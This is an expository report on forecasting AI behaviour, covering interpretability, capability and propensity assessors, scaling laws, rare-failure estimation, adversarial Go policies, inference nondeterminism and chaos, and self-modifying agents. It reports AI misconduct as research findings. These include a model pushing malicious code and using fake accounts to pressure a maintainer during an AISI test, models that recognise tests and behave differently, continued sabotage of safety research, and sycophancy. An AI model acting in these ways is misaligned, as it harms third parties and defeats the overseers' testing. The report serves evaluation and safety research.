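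In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that the field was wrong to start with a model's smallest parts, because explanations of complex systems at that level are rarely short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists forecast storms without following individual molecules. He would rather study representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty. To find the pattern for honesty, researchers can record a model's activity while it answers honestly and while it lies, then take the average difference. They can use the pattern to detect lying or to steer the model away from it.

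The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports him, since the pattern for recognising tests was a representation of this kind. According to Nanda and colleagues, SAEs did no better at the task despite years of investment. But his approach requires someone to think of the concept first and find examples of it, which would be hard for a kind of deception that nobody has imagined. SAEs and neuron inventories are better suited to finding the unexpected, so the approaches complement each other more than the argument between their supporters suggests.

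Most of these researchers would not yet base a safety decision on interpretability alone. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* recommends it as one safeguard among several, because its problems look no easier to solve than those of behavioural testing. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic that year, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of its internals had revealed the problem beforehand. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, made public about a month after Potts wrote, is closer to what he was asking for. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and would invest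 in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

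## Forecasting AI behaviour from tests and past behaviour

Potts would rely mainly on tests for now, and there is a good case for doing so even if interpretability improves. Running a system to see what it does requires no theory of the weights, works even when a developer keeps them secret, and covers the tools and filters around a model as well as the model itself. Examiners license drivers by watching them drive, without knowing how their brains control the steering. In some of the experiments on bracket classifiers and on sums, methods that ignore a model's internals did at least as well as internal signs.

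### Predictability as the goal

In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should prioritise predictability over performance. They imagine six self-driving cars with the same average success rate, 62.5 per cent. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is, while two others fail in patterns that no simple rule captures. The owner of the first car can look at a map and take the bus when the road is winding.

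The aim is to forecast what they call validity, which means whatever people care about in the result, such as whether the car arrives safely. Nobody needs to forecast every turn of the steering wheel, just as Yudkowsky didn't need Kasparov's moves to expect him to win. The forecast comes from a separate model called an assessor, which takes in facts about the task, the system and the user and gives a probability of success. Zhou and colleagues define a system's unpredictability as the lowest average penalty that any available assessor can achieve:

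unpredictability = minimum over assessors p̂ in F of the average of S(p̂, v)

Here v is the outcome, F is the set of assessors that people have the resources to build, and S is a penalty for bad forecasts. The Brier score, a common penalty, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a forecast of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 when the system succeeds and 0.64 when it fails. A forecast of 0.5 receives 0.25 either way. Because the definition depends on F, the same car can be predictable to someone who knows the road but not to someone who doesn't.

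By this definition, a system that people understand completely can still be hard to predict. Suppose a company has five departments and a program sends every complaint to the same one. Anyone who reads the program can forecast its output, but to forecast when it will be right, they have to work out where each complaint belongs, which is the task the program was meant to do. A program that always picks a wrong department is perfectly predictable but useless, so people have to look for both predictability and good performance.

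People are often poor at predicting when an AI will succeed. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which participants lost trust in an AI after it failed a question they found easy and trusted it too much after it solved a hard one. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, no better than always saying 50 per cent, while a well-calibrated predictor scored 0.15. Software did better in a study of GPT-3 models used to reformat messy data. The largest model's own confidence scored 0.096 and an external assessor scored 0.125, but the assessor could make its forecast without running the model. Rejecting every task that the assessor gave less than a 1 per cent chance of success avoided 46 per cent of failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of correct answers.

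### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

To predict how an AI system will perform on a new task, an assessor needs to describe the task in terms that also apply to familiar ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating questions. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. One question describes Sally, who leaves a marble in a basket and doesn't see Anne move it to a box, and asks where Sally will look for it. This question may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rates the questions using written instructions, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against people's.

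A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The forecast is that the model will fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. In practice the researchers train an assessor for each model on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

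They tested this on 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The table gives the chance that a forecast ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Where the test questions came from | Assessor using demand ratings | Language model trained on the question text | Assessor using numerical summaries of the words |
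|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The demand ratings help most with unfamiliar questions, which is where a forecast is most useful. Training an assessor on them takes about 4 seconds, while training the language model took 300 hours. But the score falls as the questions become less familiar, and it falls most for models that reason at length before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, it fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. The collection also had few questions hard enough to challenge the best models of the time, and models have improved a great deal since.

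Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. However, the preprint gives GPT-4o a score of 0.882 on familiar tasks and 0.852 on new ones, and these are ranking scores, not shares of correct forecasts.

The method explains failures without describing any mechanism. For example, a person can use the explanation that "the question needed more social understanding than the model has", although "social understanding" here is only a summary of the model's past successes. An instrumentalist could accept this explanation, but a realist would object that two models can have the same ability scores for different reasons and fail differently once conditions change.

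### Measuring what a model tends to do

Safety also depends on what a model is inclined to do with its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to these inclinations, or propensities. More ability never makes success less likely, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, a model might have to choose between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the best choice is the chance of $30. An extremely cautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would try for the $500.

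Each question therefore has a band of suitable propensities, from l to u, and the chance of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the model's propensity, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, A scales the peak to 1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If u is infinite, so that too much does no harm, the formula becomes the usual one for abilities.

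Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of models in either direction on four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and abilities together predicted it better than either alone. According to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which proposes a general set of propensity scales, readiness to answer helped on benchmarks where half the questions have no answer in the accompanying passage.

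These results suggest that people can measure tendencies as well as skills. But they are weak evidence about dangerous tendencies, because the researchers openly induced mild ones that the models had no reason to hide.

### Scaling laws

Some forecasts concern models that don't exist yet, and interpretability can't help with those because there are no weights to examine. Developers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted

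L = 1.69 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became.

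DeepMind's earlier Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion fragments of data. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion fragments, which takes roughly as much computation to train, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The smaller model should therefore predict text better. DeepMind trained it, named it Chinchilla, and found that it did. Other researchers have since revised the constants, but the general pattern has held up well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

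Particular abilities are harder to forecast, partly because some tasks require getting many steps right. If a model must get ten digits right in a row and has a 50 per cent chance with each, it gives the whole answer correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 per cent per digit it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Steady progress on digits can therefore look like a sudden new ability to someone who counts only whole answers. Trends can also reverse. On one task in OpenAI's report, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 did much better.

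Some measures of ability change smoothly. *Predictable artificial intelligence* cites work on software and security tasks in which an AI agent's chance of success falls along a regular curve as tasks become longer for a human expert to complete. But such a curve describes the tasks researchers have tried. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that predictions in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity that describes a falling stone also describes the Moon's orbit.

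### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Average performance says little about a disaster that happens once in a million uses. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

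To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, testers would need about 3 billion trials without one. They do not need to know how the system works to calculate this bound, but the test inputs must come from the same source as the inputs the system will receive in use. Running more trials cannot make up for a difference between the two.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test. A model that picks its words at random may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, and a tester who asks once will probably see only a refusal. They therefore estimate the probability that each request produces the bad behaviour, then look at how the highest probability grows as they try more requests. Let Q(n) be the probability that only 1 request in n reaches or exceeds. Their method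 assumes that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

They find C and k from the ten riskiest requests in the test. In the following invented example, −ln Q falls by a third each time the number of requests rises tenfold.

| Number of requests | Q(n) | −ln Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.91 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.61 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.07 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | 2.05 | Forecast |

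Jones and colleagues applied this to requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 per cent of forecasts of the riskiest request were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

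They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, such as a medical or sales adviser, and tested whether any would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecast of the highest probability of such an answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 on questions where no instructions in the test had made that answer the more likely one. Developers would most need a forecast in those cases. The model may also act differently as an agent than it does when answering such questions.

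Small probabilities add up across many uses. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent, although no single request looks risky. A developer who has measured the per-request probability could calculate this long before seeing a failure.

Like ARC's mechanistic estimates, these forecasts are meant to predict events that sampling would miss. Unlike those estimates, they work on today's language models and don't require anyone to understand the weights, but they assume that the tail keeps its shape. In the experiments, the forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test, and the test requests always came from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may change their requests in response to the model's answers.

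### Opponents who search for a weakness

A Go program's past results can be a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent that adapts to it. By the early 2020s the best programs were far stronger than any human player, and an observer with only their records would have forecast a win against almost anyone. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

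Wang and colleagues trained programs that beat KataGo, a top Go program, even though they played badly enough that amateurs could beat them. Their most effective trick was to lure KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones, then surround the ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo failed to defend the ring until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues let their programs query KataGo's network during training, which is more access than an ordinary player has, but they didn't need to understand how the network worked.

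Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They studied a version of KataGo trained on positions that exploit the weakness, put another through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and built a Go program with a different kind of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

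KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself in training, and its record predicted its results against ordinary opponents very well. But those games contained few positions like the ones its attackers created, so the 3/n bound did not apply to the attackers' positions. Testing could still reveal the weakness, since the attackers' own games were also tests, and they exposed a flaw that nobody had found by inspecting the network. To forecast how a system will do against people who want it to fail, testers have to try to make it fail, and even then they learn only about the attacks they think of.

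### What a model says and what it does

One easy way to forecast an AI agent's behaviour is to ask it what would be wrong with an action, but an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives reason to distrust the answer. In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet, and AISI ran it without the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

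This happened in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, so it was not rare. A few dozen trials were enough to reveal it once someone happened to run the right ones.

AISI then replayed the incident in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, the model frequently concluded on invalid grounds that the people were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

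The replays show that these models can identify an action as harmful and still take it. A questionnaire about ethics can therefore measure whether a model identifies harm but poorly predict what it will do during a task. Observing the model during tasks provides better evidence, provided that it behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

### Models that recognise tests

That condition is becoming harder to meet. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If better training explains it, the newer models should also attack less in real use, but an improvement caused by awareness of the test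 may not last outside it.

AISI separately tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research. Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, actively continued 7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about these results, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

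The size of the problem depends on where the awareness occurs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. If a model always behaved well when it suspected a test, and its suspicions were spread evenly across the tests, only 71 per cent of the clean trials would count as evidence, and the bound on its failure rate would rise from 3/n to about 4.2/n. Testers could offset this by running more trials.

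The suspicions were most common in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI, such as those where a model might resist shutdown or work with a lot of autonomy. If a model suspects a test in nearly every such scenario, even thousands of tests without misbehaviour may provide almost no evidence of how it would behave if it believed the situation was real. Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic or draw them from records of real use. They can also look inside the model and suppress its recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

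### What Anthropic's evidence could rule out

Evidence from tests, monitoring and past use may support only a rough judgement about today's models. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that as of July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it.

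METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The judgement therefore rests mostly on what the models cannot do. Tests measure this better than they measure how a model would act in a situation it did not identify as a test. The judgement becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

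## Nonlinear dynamics and the reproducibility of language model outputs

A model is easiest to test if the same input always produces the same output. In September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Alibaba's large Qwen3-235B model. They had switched off random sampling, so the model should always have chosen the most probable next fragment of text. Their article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times.

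All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

### Why the answers differed

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) finds that chips do most of a language model's critical arithmetic in 32 bits, and attributes the errors mainly to rounding the results to 16 bits.

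Thinking Machines Lab traced varying answers to the same prompt to changes in server traffic. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up a sum depends on the size of the batch. When traffic changes, the batch size changes, and so do the last digits of the results. Users cannot see or control the traffic, so the variation looks random to them. A common explanation is that chips run many operations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that the software adds numbers in the same order whenever it processes exactly the same set of requests.

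A tiny difference is usually harmless, because the most probable fragment stays the most probable. But it can reverse the order of two fragments that are nearly tied. The chosen fragment then becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and the texts diverge. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied such a tie by adjusting the input "The capital of France is" until two continuations had almost equal scores. They then shifted the input by up to 10⁻⁸ and recorded the top-scoring continuation at each point on a fine grid. About 16 per cent of neighbouring points had different top-scoring continuations.

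Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the modified software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, though much of the slowdown came from code not yet optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added the fix to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

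Making an answer reproducible does not make it known in advance. Someone still had to run the repaired model to find out what it would write about Feynman, just as Marxen and Buntrock had to run the busy beaver champion, even though it takes the same 47 million steps every time. Replaying a run also doesn't show what the model would write if the prompt were slightly different. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) therefore treats reproducibility and stability under small changes as separate properties.

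### How fast small errors grow

Mathematicians measure stability by following two copies of a system that start almost alike. If the first difference between them is δ, then after n steps it is typically about

δ × e^(λn)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A negative λ means that small differences shrink, and a positive one means that they grow exponentially. A system that stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating cycle and has a positive λ is called chaotic. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of at most Δ, the forecast is useful for about

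T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

steps. A standard example is the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so small errors double at each step on average. Here are two runs that start one millionth apart:

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

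The formula gives ln(1,000,000)/ln 2, or about 20 steps, for an error of one millionth to grow to order one. Measuring the initial state ten times as precisely adds only ln 10/ln 2, or about three steps.

This limit doesn't come from computational irreducibility, because the rule has an exact shortcut. If x = sin²(a), the next value is sin²(2a), and the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿa). Anyone who knew a to over 300 decimal places could compute step 1,000 directly. By contrast, Antihydra starts at exactly 8, but nobody has a shortcut that settles whether it halts.

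### Chaos in random neural networks

Neural networks can be chaotic too. In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied large networks in which every neuron affects every other through a random connection. *Ergodicity Breaking and High-Dimensional Chaos in Random Recurrent Networks* (2025) writes a version of their model as

rate of change of xᵢ = −xᵢ + tanh(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ)

where xᵢ is the activity of neuron i and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection to it from neuron j. The first term makes activity fade. The second feeds in the other neurons' activity, and the function tanh keeps that input between −1 and 1. In the simplest case the connection strengths have an average of 0 and a variance of g²/N, where N is the number of neurons.

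The network's behaviour then depends on g. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that in a very large network, all activity dies out if g is below 1. Above 1, weak activity grows faster than it fades, and the network becomes chaotic. Sompolinsky and his colleagues argued that the number of independent directions in which errors grow is proportional to N. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) derives this result along with the full set of Lyapunov exponents.

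The theory that predicts the chaos also describes the statistics of a typical neuron's activity. Someone who knows only the distribution the connection strengths were drawn from can therefore predict how strongly neurons will fluctuate, but not the activity of any particular neuron much later.

### Where divergence builds up in a language model

These networks have random weights and run indefinitely, whereas a language model is trained and sends each input through its layers once. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that a transformer has only between 6 and about 100 layers. A difference can grow from layer to layer, but the pass ends too soon for long-run growth to be meaningful. When the model generates text, however, it runs in a loop that can last many thousands of steps. Farid lists the Lyapunov exponent of this loop as not yet measured.

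One difficulty is that language models produce text as discrete tokens. Two slightly different internal states usually lead to the same token, so the difference doesn't show in the text until two tokens are almost equally likely and it changes which one the model chooses. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, observed this in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They switched off random sampling and slightly changed the numbers that represent the prompt. In about 90 per cent of cases, the runs with and without the change produced the same text for a while, then chose different tokens and quickly diverged. These sudden jumps prevented a reliable estimate of the Lyapunov exponent.

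Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the model's attention could reach. With windows of intermediate size, the texts never diverged, because the disturbed prompt left the window before it had changed any fragment. Attention therefore seems to carry the disturbance forward, at least in this small model.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) avoids the jumps by feeding a model the average of all possible next fragments, weighted by their probabilities, instead of one chosen fragment. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this loop either repeated itself or became chaotic, depending on steering and on the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. In the smallest model, changing only the batch layout, which alters rounding errors, changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but 7 of 192 repeating ones. Whether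 a rounding error matters thus depends on the state of the loop. These loops differ from ordinary text generation because they keep the prompt and window fixed.

Jones also tested ordinary sampling in three reasoning models solving mathematical word problems. Changing the batch layout changed 10 to 22 per cent of the final answers, nearly always on problems where the model had hit a length limit. For 477 problems that a model finished within the limits both times, the answer never changed. This suggests that two chains of reasoning can diverge and still reach the same result. But when Jones gave one of the models a larger limit, 17 per cent of its answers still changed, so he does not claim to have established how often answers change when the reasoning runs to completion.

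### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent's loop also passes through tools and the outside world, so one different command can change everything it sees afterwards. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's consistency on each task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has an average consistency of 1. An agent that solves every task half the time has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that overall reliability, which includes consistency, had improved much less than accuracy.

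*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Its scores varied on only about a quarter of the tasks, so people can use repeated runs to find where it is dependable. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agents took 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and inconsistency predicted failure.

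*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) finds that committees of language models can also turn tiny changes into different decisions, and that removing randomness does not fully prevent this. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Reformatting the same persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75.2 percentage points. Despite the paper's title, such a shift need not involve chaos. If a format reliably raises or lowers cooperation, testers can measure the effect once and then predict it.

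### Whether errors become less consistent over long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so in a consistent way. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

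The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. The same pattern appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because harder questions take longer. Accuracy was similar in the longer and shorter attempts.

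Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to err less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent cannot use this method for actions it cannot undo.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their experiments are good evidence that long tasks make errors less consistent, but weaker evidence about goals, because the tasks had clear right answers and the researchers believe that training had not given the models a badly specified objective on them. They acknowledge that consistent errors (bias) could dominate where training had given the models such an objective.

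Their measure also gives rare failures a high score for incoherence. If each run either passes or fails, and a model fails in a share p of them, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The total error is p, so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of that error, is 1 − p. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's hacking test, so it would score 79 per cent. Yet in the worst run it used fake accounts to push its malicious code, so an agent can vary widely between runs and still act with a clear purpose within one.

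### What remains predictable in a chaotic system

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that nobody can derive a neural network's large-scale behaviour from the activity of its neurons, and compares networks' sensitivity to small changes with that of the weather. Edward Lorenz discovered this sensitivity in a simple model of the atmosphere in 1963, and it limits weather forecasts however good the measurements are. Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but they can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

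The rule x → 4x(1 − x) allows the same kind of forecast. From almost any starting value, the long-run share of steps on which x is below some level c is (2/π) arcsin(√c), or about 20 per cent for c = 0.1. This formula follows from the rule, so sensitivity and nonlinearity alone do not prevent people from deriving a system's overall behaviour from its structure. They also do not explain why ARC cannot derive the accuracy of its 432-parameter network, which runs for only ten steps.

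Farid gives an example from language models, which sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. If the next fragment of the phrase has a score that is higher than its only serious rival's by a gap G, the chance that random sampling picks the rival is

1/(1 + e^(G/temperature))

With a gap of 5, this is about 1 in 150 at a temperature of 1 and about 1 in 22,000 at a temperature of 0.5. The text inside the loop is fixed until the model leaves it, so Farid could calculate the exact chance of escape from a single run without random sampling. In GPT-2 and another small family of models, as the phrase repeated, the gap grew and then levelled off, which made longer loops harder to leave.

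Knowing a system's structure can help predict when events will happen, even if the system is capable of chaos. Near the settings where one of Jones's repeating loops disappears, the model lingers around the old pattern before moving on. He used the network's derivatives to predict how long it would linger, and 42 of 48 predictions came within one cycle of the measured time. He also proved that above a certain temperature the feedback loop always settles into the same state, wherever it starts. In the smallest model, however, that temperature is over 1,000 times the highest at which he found chaos without steering, so the guarantee has little practical use.

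Simpler bounds can be more useful. However chaotic x is, it always stays between 0 and 1. Similarly, an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it if the permission system has no flaws. People who rely on this limit need to verify the permission system, but they don't need to predict the agent's path.

Statistical forecasts of a chaotic system, like estimates from tests, hold only while conditions stay the same. According to the University of Cambridge, Matthew Colbrook and colleagues (2026) also constructed mathematical systems that no learning algorithm can reliably analyse, even with unlimited observations. The university suggests that a similar instability may explain why chatbots drift in long answers, but the researchers tested their methods on Arctic sea ice, not on chatbots.

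## Agents that rewrite their own code or weights

A chaotic system can be hard to predict even though its rule stays fixed. For example, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. A language model's weights also normally stay the same while it writes an answer. An agent that edits its own code or weights changes the rule as it runs, so an explanation that was correct when someone checked it may later be wrong. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that some companies think a breakthrough in self-improving AI is close and are raising hundreds of millions in capital.

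How much of an explanation expires depends on what changes:

| What changes | Example | Effect on an earlier explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The code around the model | The agent gets a new tool for editing files | An account of the model's weights still holds, but an account of how the whole agent works may not |
| The weights | The model trains on new examples | Circuits and features that researchers found earlier may have moved, changed or disappeared |
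| Stored memory | The agent saves a note that its last attempt was too lenient | The mechanism is the same, but the agent now gets different inputs and may act differently |

Even if the weights stay the same, new code or a new note can give the model inputs unlike those on which researchers tested their interpretation. The interpretation can then fail for the same reason as some forecasts about the bracket classifiers.

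### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes only the code around a model. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and a short Python program that gives the model two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files and overwrites entire files.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds only the original agent. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants, but every agent has some chance of being picked. A fixed procedure uses the logs of that agent's test results to propose a new feature, and the agent writes the feature into a copy of its code. The copy attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than the agent it was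 copied from.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, it rose further, from 14 to 38 per cent. Some of that extra gain is probably luck, because selecting the highest of many scores tends to select agents that happened to do well on those tasks.

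The best agents could view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose among them. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every edit, progress soon levelled off. Progress was also worse when they dropped the archive of earlier versions and always edited the latest one.

### What people could foresee from readable edits

Every edit was ordinary code and came with a written proposal. The edits were therefore far easier to read than changes to a network's weights, but their effects were still not easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues tested every new agent because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that an edit would help. They give the example of a testing tool that works well in one setup and confuses the agent in another.

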